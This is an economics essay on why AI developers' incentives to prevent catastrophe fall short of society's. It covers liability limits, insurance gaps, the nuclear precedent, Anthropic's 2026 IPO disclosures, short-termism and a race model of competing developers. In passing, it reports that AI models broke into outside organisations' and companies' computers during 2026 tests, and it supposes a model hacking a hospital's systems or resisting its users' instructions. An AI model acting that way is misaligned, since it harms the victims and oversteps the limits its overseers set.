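Suppose the hypothetical company has a net worth of $100 billion. If its model did $2 trillion of harm, the company would pay out everything it had and go bankrupt, and the victims would bear the other $1.9 trillion. The company's expected loss from releasing now is therefore 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, compared with $20 billion for society. If the company also keeps all $10 billion of the benefits, releasing now is worth $9 billion to it. Delaying for perfect tests is still worth $6.93 billion, so the company releases the model now.

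In general, if p is the probability of the flaw:

Company's expected loss = p × min(harm, assets)

Here "min" means the smaller of the two amounts. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses this situation. Lawyers call people and firms "judgment proof" when they cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. Even if courts hold such a firm liable for every accident, it will take too little care, because it does not pay for harm beyond its assets.

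| | Society | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from releasing now | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| Value of releasing now | −$10 billion | $9 billion |
| Chance of a flaw at which releasing now breaks even | 0.5% | 10% |
| Most that a delay for perfect tests can cost and still be the best choice | $10 billion | $0.91 billion |
| Value of improving the tests from 80% to 100% of flaws | $4 billion | $0.19 billion |

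The last row may matter most in practice. Better tests were the most useful thing the company could buy, but its incentive to buy them is about a twentieth of society's.

The size of a disaster also stops mattering to the company once the harm is large enough to bankrupt it. A flaw that did $20 trillion of harm would cost the company the same $100 billion as one that did $2 trillion. The fat tails that could dominate society's calculation therefore have no effect on the company's.

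The company may leave out benefits to others as well as harm. In the example, it bears 5% of the harm, so it is too willing to release only if it keeps more than 5% of the benefits. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. A company that kept 2% would be too cautious about a $2 trillion disaster. It would be too willing to release only if the harm exceeded $5 trillion, because its share of the harm would then be less than 2%. So the case that developers take too much risk is strongest for the largest disasters.

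Some real developers also have much more to lose than $100 billion. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at the price of its November share offering, counting only outstanding shares, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If the company in the example had that much to lose, it would break even at a 0.9% chance of a flaw, less than twice society's figure. But if the harm were $20 trillion, the company's break-even probability would be eighteen times society's.

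Victims could collect far less than $1.1 trillion, because most of that value is expected profit that would vanish in a disaster. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the offering brought in about $79 billion more. Together these come to roughly a tenth of $2 trillion. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, so its suppliers could compete with the victims for the money.

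### What courts can repair

Liability law works best when the company can afford the damage. If the flaw would do $50 billion of harm and courts made the company pay all of it, the company's expected loss would equal society's. But victims would have to win their cases, and if they had only an even chance of proving that the model was responsible, the company would count only half the harm.

If a catastrophe killed everyone, no one would be left to bring a claim and no court would be left to hear it. People who would have been born later can't sue either. American courts also rarely compensate businesses that lose trade without suffering injury or property damage, so a firm's liability could exclude much of the cost. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* cites an estimate by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI, that a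 catastrophe could do about $100 billion of direct damage and trillions more if insurers, customers and investors then withdrew from AI. The start-up has a commercial interest in an alarming estimate, but its distinction between direct and wider losses is sound.

Legislators can require a company to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy liability insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that both rules can make firms more careful, though they can also shut out small firms that would do worthwhile work. Insurance gives a firm more reason to be careful when insurers can observe how careful it is, and less reason otherwise.

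If the company in the example had to insure against the whole $2 trillion, a fair premium for releasing the untested model would be $20 billion. The premium after perfect tests would be almost nothing, so the company would delay the release. But if insurers couldn't tell a good test from a bad one, they would charge the same for both, and the company would save nothing on its premium by paying for the good one.

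### What insurers will cover

No insurer sells $2 trillion of cover. The reinsurer Munich Re offers a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. That limit is one forty-thousandth of the harm in the example. The head of Testudo, another AI insurer, told the Journal that the biggest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

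The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that in 2025 OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money for claims. Such a reserve could help the company survive a lawsuit, but it wouldn't increase the total it could lose.

Insurers are reluctant to cover AI losses partly because many could occur at once. House fires in Ohio and Texas are largely independent, so an insurer can spread the risk across many houses. But a flaw in a model that thousands of businesses use could produce thousands of claims at the same time. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thought insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but he worried about correlated losses, according to a Financial Times article quoted in aicentral's *The coverage gap*.

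Many insurers have also prepared to drop AI from ordinary business policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions in 2025. The broadest one removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims that arise from generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes) describes a review of filings up to 31 July 2026 that found 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions, 2,369 of them in force.

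Those records overstate how much cover insurers have withdrawn. An exclusion in force is one that an insurer may add to a policy, and AIG says it adopts the standard forms automatically. In July, a lawyer told Insurance Journal (2026) that nobody yet knew how widely insurers would use the exclusions, and Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* still called the rollout limited in the autumn. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to seek cover from other insurers.

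Insurance exclusions weaken a developer's incentives less than they seem to, because a company without insurance pays for its own accidents and so has a reason to avoid them. But it loses an outsider with money at stake who checks its work. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how such checks can work well, with firms adopting safer practices to earn lower premiums until those practices become industry standards. However, an insurer that can lose at most $50 million will look for problems that cost about that much, and it has no financial reason to spend a year searching for a flaw that could do $2 trillion of harm.

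### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power has had the same problem since the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American operators must now buy $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all the operators in the country share the excess, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The insurance and the shared payments together come to about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing above that, and Congress decides whether to compensate the remaining victims.

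Sharing the cost of an accident gives each nuclear operator a reason to care how the others run their plants. AI developers could form a similar pool, which would give victims more than any one company's insurance does, but still far too little in the worst cases. Compensation for Fukushima has passed 10 trillion yen, several times the American limit on operators' liability. Japan sets no such limit, yet TEPCO, which ran the plant, could pay only with the government's help.

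The American system therefore pays for moderate accidents and relies largely on a regulator to prevent catastrophic ones, since the regulator can close a plant before anything goes wrong. Some people in the AI industry have called for a government backstop for their own liabilities. Without such a regulator, a backstop would compensate victims but would not make developers more careful, and it could make them less careful if it also protected their assets.

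### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, because most of the expected harm comes from disasters too large to compensate. When a smaller accident shows that a developer ran such a risk, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the harm that could have happened. Weil would also impose strict liability, which makes a developer pay even if it was careful, and require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities.

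In the example, the company's calculation leaves out $19 billion of the expected harm. Suppose that releasing the untested model also carries a 20% chance of a smaller accident that the tests would have prevented, such as the model breaking into a hospital's computers and doing $100 million of damage. If the company had to pay $95 billion in punitive damages after such an accident, its expected loss would rise by 0.2 × 95 = $19 billion. Releasing now would then be worth −$10 billion to the company, the same as to society.

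Punishing near misses works only if they are common enough. If the chance of the smaller accident were 10%, the damages would have to be $190 billion, which the company couldn't pay, just as it couldn't pay compensation for the catastrophe. Weil concedes in a comment on his framework that it won't deter disasters that are unlikely to be preceded by smaller incidents.

Developers could also prevent the near misses and leave the greater danger in place. A company might block its model from hospital networks without finding out why it breaks into them. Weil acknowledged this in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. His answer is to tie punitive damages to how much the precautions needed to prevent the small accident would also have reduced the chance of the large one. A court would find that very hard to estimate.

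Courts might not allow such awards. In 2003 the US Supreme Court held that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and punitive damages of $95 billion would be 950 times compensation of $100 million. Weil's idea would probably need new legislation as well as willing judges.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mainly fill gaps until regulators take over. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people. He is right about the problem, and liability doesn't require anyone to specify the right precautions in advance. But even his version gives a developer little reason to stop if a catastrophe would come without warning, so regulation has to do more than fill gaps in that case.

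### What Anthropic told its investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing, with about 90 pages on risks. The company reported concerns, some of them internal, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), it also acknowledged that its most capable models had shown abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. It described its safeguards as incomplete and said that people had already got around some of them.

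The company also told investors that its existing insurance might not cover its liabilities. After a catastrophe, it said, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity (quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). This supports the example's basic point, since a developer has now told investors that it could cause more harm than anyone can insure.

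Readers disagreed about how candid Anthropic was in its S-1. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, thought its risk disclosures might be the wildest ever from a company going public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, used the passive voice and played down the danger. Both have a point. Ordinary companies don't list human extinction as a risk, but "concerns have been raised" is weak wording when the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

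Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the prospectus covers AI's financial risks to Anthropic's shareholders but omits the harm its products could do to everyone else. The filing mentions job losses and rogue agents, he says, because they might become an expense for the company. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", and notes that Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, must already report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects.

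A prospectus exists to protect investors, so this one naturally focuses on them. But Chakravorti is right about the gap. In the example, a company that published only its own possible losses would report $1 billion of expected harm and omit $19 billion. His remedy needs more work, because it would draw on a register of 103 AI risks, compiled with Oxfam, that concentrates on harm people have already suffered, such as that of a Dutch family wrongly flagged for fraud. Such a register would omit a catastrophe that has never happened. To cover one, the statement would need estimates of how likely disasters of several sizes are and who would bear the losses, and someone outside the company would have to check those estimates.

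The warnings did not put investors off. Bloomberg Law reported orders for about six times the shares available, and the price rose by about a third at the opening. Strong demand doesn't show that investors think a catastrophe is unlikely. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. An investor who had sold the shares would be no better off in that case, so the share price is very weak evidence about how likely extinction is.

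### Founders would die too

A company's founders and staff would suffer in a global catastrophe along with everyone else, so the $100 billion limit leaves out some harm they care about. Anthropic has about 5,300 staff, whose lives would be worth $53 billion at $10 million each. If the catastrophe killed all of them and the company counted their lives in full, its break-even probability would fall from 10% to about 6.5%. Counting four relatives of each person as well would lower it to 2.7%, still more than five times society's 0.5%. A disaster that killed everyone would also do far more than $2 trillion of harm, so the real gap between the company's and society's break-even probabilities would be wider.

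Many disasters would not harm a firm's staff. A cyberattack that shut down another country's hospitals could do enormous damage without hurting anyone in San Francisco.

People who build AI may care about strangers as well as themselves. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei promised at Anthropic's listing to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. Such concern could close more of the gap than self-interest does, but it depends on who stays at the firm. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* describes an Anthropic researcher who quit in September, warning that the leading developers were "gambling with our lives". If the most worried people resign, the remaining staff will on average be less worried. Amodei's own estimate of the danger has not stopped him from building the technology,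 which suggests that fear of dying does little to restrain someone who also expects great benefits or thinks rivals would go ahead anyway.

### Shareholders own the rest of the economy

A pension fund that owns shares in many companies loses money if one of them damages the others. Suppose a fund owns 1% of every listed company, including the developer, and half of the $2 trillion of harm would fall on listed companies. Releasing the model now would earn the fund 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, while a catastrophe would cost it 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. The fund's break-even probability of catastrophe is therefore 1%, which is only twice society's and a tenth of the developer's. The fund has much more reason than the developer to prefer delaying and testing.

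Diversified funds don't run AI companies; if they did, this would close most of the gap. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes on ordinary matters, and their wealth is concentrated in the company. Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion and also sell it computing power, so they gain from its growth as both shareholders and suppliers. Even an influential fund would notice only the losses that affected share prices. The deaths of people who own no shares and work for no listed company would barely affect those prices.

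### Reputation

An accident can drive away a company's customers long before a lawsuit bankrupts the company. If an accident does $1 billion of damage and drives away customers worth $30 billion, the company loses $31 billion. Reputation therefore gives companies a strong reason to avoid small and medium-sized accidents, including some that courts would never punish.

It adds nothing to the largest losses, because a company that has lost everything has no reputation left to protect:

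Company's loss = min(harm it must pay for + lost business, value of the company)

With $2 trillion of harm, the first term is already far larger than the second. Reputation can help prevent a catastrophe only by making near misses expensive, as Weil's punitive damages would. It has the same weakness, because a company can protect its reputation by hiding near misses as well as by preventing them.

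The incidents of 2026 don't suggest that near misses are very expensive yet. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests, and investors still rushed to buy its shares afterwards. They might have paid even more without the incidents, but the company could plainly bear any such cost.

Caution can also hurt a firm's reputation. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned of "significant reputational harm" from its dispute with the Pentagon, which began after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Some customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts because of the dispute.

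## How do short-term incentives and competition work against planning ahead?

A patient company with no rivals would still take too much risk with its model, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Real developers also face short-termism and competition, which people often confuse. Short-termism means managers give later profits and losses less weight than the company's owners would want. Competition means a company that waits loses customers, staff or funding to a rival.

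Short-term incentives and competition can each exist without the other. A monopoly whose executives earn bonuses for hitting this quarter's sales target might rush out a model even though no rival could overtake it. A family firm that plans for the owners' grandchildren might also rush one out if a rival was about to take the market permanently. The remedies also differ. Paying executives in shares that they can't sell for years may make a firm more patient, but a patient firm might race even harder because it cares more about the decades of profit that the winner could earn.

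Short-termism discourages precautions because they cost money now and prevent losses later. An executive who discounts the future at 8% a year treats a $10 billion loss in five years as a $6.8 billion loss today. An executive who discounts it at 30% a year treats the same loss as $2.7 billion, and so would turn down a $4 billion precaution that was certain to prevent it.

### Do executives sacrifice the long term?

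The best-known evidence that short-term incentives work against planning ahead comes from *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, a 2005 paper by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal. They surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 more at length. They asked what the executives might do if profits looked likely to miss the target near the end of a quarter. About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance. About 55% said they would delay a new project, even if the company lost some value as a result. Separately, 78% said they would give up some long-term value to keep profits smooth, though most would give up only a small amount.

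Safety testing is an easy expense to cut in this way, because outsiders may not notice for years. Still, only about a tenth of the executives whom the researchers approached took part, and they described what they would do rather than what they had done. Their answers are probably honest, since they had little reason to make themselves look worse than they were. But an executive who would postpone a factory repair by three months wouldn't necessarily risk a catastrophe.

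The law professor Mark Roe argues in *Missing the Target* (2022) that people blame too much on impatient investors. Research by American businesses has grown as a share of the economy, when it should have shrunk if investors punished long-term spending. Investors have also paid high prices for shares in companies such as Amazon and Tesla, whose profits lay far in the future. Roe thinks many of the harms that people attribute to short-termism are really externalities, since even a company with a hundred-year horizon will pollute a river if the harm falls on other people.

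Both sides could be right, since many managers may trim worthwhile spending at the end of a bad quarter while investors fund companies that promise enormous growth. Roe's figures for total research spending can't show whether firms spend enough on safety, because the total also rises when a developer spends more on making models more capable. His point about externalities matters most for AI, since even a patient developer can't lose more than it is worth, however much harm it causes.

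A stock market listing could change how an AI developer works. Shai Bernstein, in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), compared companies that listed with companies that filed to list and then withdrew. The listed companies' own inventions became less influential, as measured by citations in later patents, and many of their skilled inventors left. The companies partly compensated by buying inventions from outside. A developer that lost its best safety researchers after listing would find them harder to replace than inventions.

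### What Anthropic's accounts suggest

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Skipping a release wouldn't necessarily cost the company that share of its revenue. Customers move to the newest version of Claude because it's available, and many would keep using the old one if nothing replaced it. The loss would depend on how many switched to a rival.

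They would have plenty of choice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have taken turns in the lead. Open models, which anyone can download, are only about four months behind, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI cited in Yeni Şafak. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, after OpenAI made a much larger cut in July.

Anthropic had also signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases by 10 November 2026, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest runs to 2045. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that Anthropic has to book much of its capacity years ahead, before it knows how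 much customers will use. If it held back a model for safety reasons, it would still have to pay many of these bills.

Those bills wouldn't bankrupt Anthropic soon, because its cash and short-term investments in September, together with the proceeds of its share offering, come to almost three times the $70.7 billion. The company could afford a delay of a few months, though it would be expensive. It might not be able to afford a pause of several years, because it signed these contracts assuming its sales would keep growing.

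Anthropic's accounts don't fit the usual picture of short-termism very well. In the third quarter, the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It attributed the change mainly to $5 billion of computing power on short-term contracts, which cost far more than long-term ones, and a $2 billion charge for its donation matching programme. Executives like those in the 2005 survey would have rented less computing power just before a listing. Anthropic accepted a worse quarter to serve customers and develop models sooner, which looks more like competition than short-termism.

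Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that don't adopt similar ones. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the company won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

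Anthropic said in its amended filing that it "may imminently meet" its safety framework's definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI, as Rijo notes. It also told investors that using AI in its own research might improve its models faster than it could develop safeguards for them, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). The company may therefore feel the most pressure to hurry just when it needs more time for testing. However, the prospectus also disclosed that the company had put off training a powerful new model because of security concerns.

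### What the $83 share price doesn't prove

On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed eight days earlier. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, up 17%, although the main American share indices fell by more than 2%. So neither the warning about falling behind less careful rivals nor the warnings about catastrophe put investors off.

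Some readers may have paid the warnings little attention. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, IPO expert Jay Ritter pointed out that companies commonly disclose long lists of risks, so readers learn to skim them. But Anthropic's 93 pages were unusually long. SpaceX, which went public in June, disclosed 38 pages of risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

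Anthropic's share price can't show whether the market prefers safety to speed, although SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggested in June that a premium valuation would mean it does. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year, and investors would have paid a lot for that growth whatever they thought of its safety work. A fair test would need a listed developer that was growing as fast and taking fewer precautions, and there isn't one. OpenAI, the closest comparison, plans to wait until 2027 to go public.

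Investors paid this price two months after Amodei had called on the industry to slow down, so it doesn't prove that they would punish caution. Financial news did visibly move their estimates. Some investors cut their valuation from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week after Anthropic disclosed some of its results, according to the Arizona Daily Star.

Shareholders can press Anthropic for faster releases by selling their shares, because a lower share price would make it harder for the company to raise money and to pay staff in shares. They can't force faster releases by voting, since the founders have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Nobody will know how strong the pressure from selling is until Anthropic delays a model that investors were counting on.

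### A model of the race

Competition can make developers careless even if none of them is impatient. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, explains why with a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

Each of n teams has a random level of skill, c, between 0 and μ. Each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI won't cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. The most skilled team usually wins when μ is large, but when μ is small, a team can win by taking fewer precautions.

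A team scores 1 if it wins without a disaster, and every team scores 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − e, where e ("enmity") measures how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. If all the teams choose the same level of safety, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, δ, raises its chance of winning by δ/μ. Turning a loss into a win is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the team gains esδ/μ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster is now higher by δ, which costs it δ/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

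s = μ / (ne), up to a maximum of 1

Adding teams makes each team less careful, because a team with many rivals probably won't win and so has less to lose by being careless. More enmity between teams also makes them less careful, because winning matters more to them.

If each team knows only its own skill, it chooses:

s = c / (1 + (n − 1)e), up to a maximum of 1

If every team knows every other team's skill, the leader looks over its shoulder at the team in second place:

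s = (leader's skill − second team's skill) / e, up to a maximum of 1

A leader can take every precaution without being overtaken if it is far ahead, but almost none if it is barely ahead. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from these formulas with μ set to 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
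| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More competitors make a disaster more likely in every column, except when enmity is close to zero and each team knows only its own skill. The best of five teams is likely to be more skilled than the best of two, so it can be more careful and still win.

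More information also raises the risk here, which *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls counterintuitive. Teams with no information behave as though they were in an average race. Once they know where they stand, those in a close race cut their precautions, and the extra care of a team with a long lead doesn't make up for it. Developers today are nearest to the right-hand column, because they can judge roughly how good their rivals' models are from public tests and frequent releases.

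The information in the model is about developers' skill, so the model doesn't show that they should keep their safety work secret. If developers could also check each other's precautions, each could agree to be careful as long as the others were, but the model leaves that possibility out.

The model's biggest simplification is to assume one race with one winner. In 2026 several developers make money at once and the lead keeps changing, so a developer can easily survive losing a round, and enmity should be fairly low. Recursive self-improvement could change that if the first company to achieve it pulled away from everyone else. The model also counts only the risk from the winner's AI, but the losers' AIs can cause disasters too.

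Lowering enmity makes the race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to an agreement in which developers promise to give away a large share of any enormous profits. Losing the race would then hurt less, so developers would have less reason to cut corners. When no developer is clearly ahead, such an agreement can in theory lead to full safety and leave every firm better off on average. It would have less effect on a team that wants to win for power or prestige, and the firms would have to trust each other to pay.

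There is some evidence of the behaviour the model predicts. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes that frontier models should need official approval, cites a report that OpenAI "pressured" its safety team to "speed through" tests to meet a launch date. The paper attributes this to competition, but an internal deadline could have the same effect at a company with no rivals, so the case doesn't separate the effect of competition from that of short-term incentives.

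### Can a careful company protect everyone else?

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety concerns and started another company. In the race model, an extra team usually increases the danger. The founders might reply that the model treats all teams alike, and that a more careful developer could take customers away from reckless ones.

In *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, the economist Joshua Gans (2025) tests a stronger version of this idea. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, poses real dangers, that someone can build a safe version, and that some funders will accept lower returns to pay for it. These assumptions should favour a careful organisation, yet he concludes that such an organisation couldn't minimise the harm from unrestricted products sold by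 ordinary companies.

His argument depends on what happens after both products exist. Suppose a customer values the safe product at $100 a month and the unrestricted one at $130, because it refuses fewer requests, and each costs $40 a month to supply. The ordinary company can sell the unrestricted product for as little as $40 without losing money, which leaves the customer $90 better off. To match that, the careful organisation would have to charge $10 for the safe product and lose $30 a month on each customer, or $36 billion a year if it had 100 million customers.

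The ordinary company can predict before it builds anything that the careful organisation will give up such an expensive price war, so it goes ahead. Being first to market with a safe product therefore doesn't stop anyone else from releasing a dangerous one. An earlier version of the paper, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, made the stronger claim that the careful organisation would have neither the incentive nor the ability to push the unrestricted product out of use. The published version attributes the problem to cost, which seems more realistic.

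The conclusion would change if customers preferred the safe product. In the example, if they valued it at $130 and the unrestricted one at $100, the careful organisation could charge up to $70 and still win every customer. The conclusion could also change if the careful organisation persuaded a government to ban the unrestricted product, or if a few users caused most of the harm and the organisation had to win over only them. The last possibility is unlikely to help much, since criminals and reckless users value the unrestricted product most.

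If safe AGI turns out to be impossible, or far more expensive to build, the careful organisation does even worse. Anthropic also differs somewhat from the organisation Gans describes. It has to earn enough to pay for its computing power, and its investors expect a return, so it can't afford a price war that a charity with the same aims might consider.

### "Someone else will build it anyway"

People who work on a dangerous technology often say that if they stopped, someone else would build it. Sometimes this is true and means that stopping would achieve nothing, but that depends on what the rival would do and what harm that would cause.

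Suppose two companies have nearly identical models that can help design a virus, and one is certain to publish its model's weights this week. If the other publishes too, criminals gain very little because they already have what they need, so the second company would prevent almost no harm by holding back.

Each release usually adds its own risk. One company's model might resist its users' instructions while the other's doesn't, or the companies might have customers in different industries. If each release carries an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance from both is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. If one company holds back while its rival goes ahead, the chance falls to 1%. That reduction of 0.99 percentage points is nearly all of the 1% risk its own release would have carried.

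A company might also argue that its release keeps a riskier one off the market. If its model carries a 1% risk and would prevent the release of a rival's model with a 3% risk, holding back makes the world more dangerous. This is the best form of the argument, and it could justify a careful company's decision to compete, but only if the rival stays out of the market. In 2026, developers have mostly released their models alongside each other's.

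Most real cases fall between these. In the release example, releasing immediately meant $20 billion of expected harm, and delaying for perfect tests was worth $16.93 billion more to society than releasing immediately. If a rival would cause some of that harm anyway, delaying prevents only the rest. The argument that "someone else will build it" therefore favors immediate release only if the rival would cause more than about 85% of the expected harm anyway (16.93 ÷ 20).

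Competition makes waiting cost the company more than it costs society. In the original example, delaying reduced the company's earnings from $10 billion to $7 billion. If a rival released a model in the meantime and kept a third of the customers, the company would earn only about $4.7 billion, so the delay would cost it about $5.3 billion instead of $3 billion. Society doesn't lose the extra $2.3 billion, because those customers still get a model from the rival.

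A delay can be useful even if a rival is certain to catch up. A company with a model that finds flaws in software could give software makers four months to repair them before an equally good open model appears. If they repaired half, attackers would have half as many to use. Amodei makes a similar case for the whole industry, arguing that an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the danger, in an essay quoted in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026).

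The claim also becomes self-fulfilling when everyone believes it. If five developers each release a model with an independent 1% risk because they expect the others to, the total risk is 4.9%. A developer that held back alone would remove only about a fifth of that risk. This gives all five good reason to seek an agreement or a law that covers them all, but little reason to carry on as before.

### When being careful pays

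Some people in business think competition will make AI safer. Lucas Wyland Walter, a co-founder of two software companies, told Observer that responsible development is "commercially valuable" because companies need systems they can trust for important decisions. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road similarly linked models' misbehaviour to Anthropic's ability to keep growing in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*.

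Anthropic's sales are consistent with this. Menlo Ventures, one of its investors, estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on language models through APIs. But businesses may choose Claude because it writes good code rather than because they trust it, and the estimate can't distinguish between these reasons.

Customers also pay mainly for the kinds of safety they notice. A bank will pay more for a model that doesn't make up account balances or delete records without permission. It gains almost nothing from a safeguard that stops the model from helping a stranger make a weapon, and that safeguard might make the model refuse some of the bank's harmless requests. The two kinds of safety overlap, because a model that stays within its instructions is more useful to the bank and also less likely to break into other companies' computers, as several models did in 2026. Competition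 gives developers good reasons to keep models within their instructions, but much weaker reasons to prevent them from helping people make biological weapons.

Developers also have a stake in their rivals' safety. According to Boston 25 News, Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving "any frontier AI" could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its own business. A developer that finds a cheap way to make models safer therefore has a reason to share it.

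In the race model, sharing precautions that slow teams down less could greatly reduce the chance of disaster. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and no knowledge of anyone's skill, that chance was 60%. If a new technique halved how much precautions slow a team down, skill would matter twice as much by comparison. μ would double from 2 to 4, s would rise from 0.4 to 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall to 20%, even if no team became more public-spirited. A company that wants to make its rivals safer may therefore achieve more by giving away a good monitoring system than by setting an example of restraint that costs its rivals money to follow.

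A leading company can also influence the rules. Politicians are more likely to listen to a developer with the best models than to one that stopped competing on principle, and a rule that binds everyone removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful. Moran reports that Amodei said on the day of the listing that his goal was to improve the industry "regardless of whether Anthropic is winning or losing". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX echoed his call in September for a coordinated slowdown.

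A company that calls for a joint slowdown gives up little until its competitors agree to one. Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards, and David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety. However dangerous the race becomes, a company can say that it needs to stay at the front to have influence. The claim is more believable if the company supports specific rules that would cost it money and says in advance what would make it stop.

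## Which commitments could bind a firm to act on what it foresees?

A company can cheaply promise to be careful with a model that doesn't exist yet. Keeping the promise becomes expensive once the model is finished and customers want it. In the release example, a company worth $100 billion stood to gain $9 billion by releasing immediately and $6.93 billion by delaying for perfect tests. If it had promised years earlier to delay, breaking the promise would gain it about $2.1 billion. A company that cares only about money will keep its promise if:

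Chance of enforcement × penalty > gain from breaking the promise

If the penalty had a 50% chance of being enforced, it would have to exceed $4.1 billion. If a rival would also take a third of the customers during the delay, the company would gain about $4.4 billion by breaking the promise, and the penalty would have to be nearly $9 billion.

Few promises carry penalties that large. A company can instead hand the decision to people who gain less from breaking the promise. With either approach, the strength of a commitment depends on who can invoke it, who can change it, and what happens if the company ignores it.

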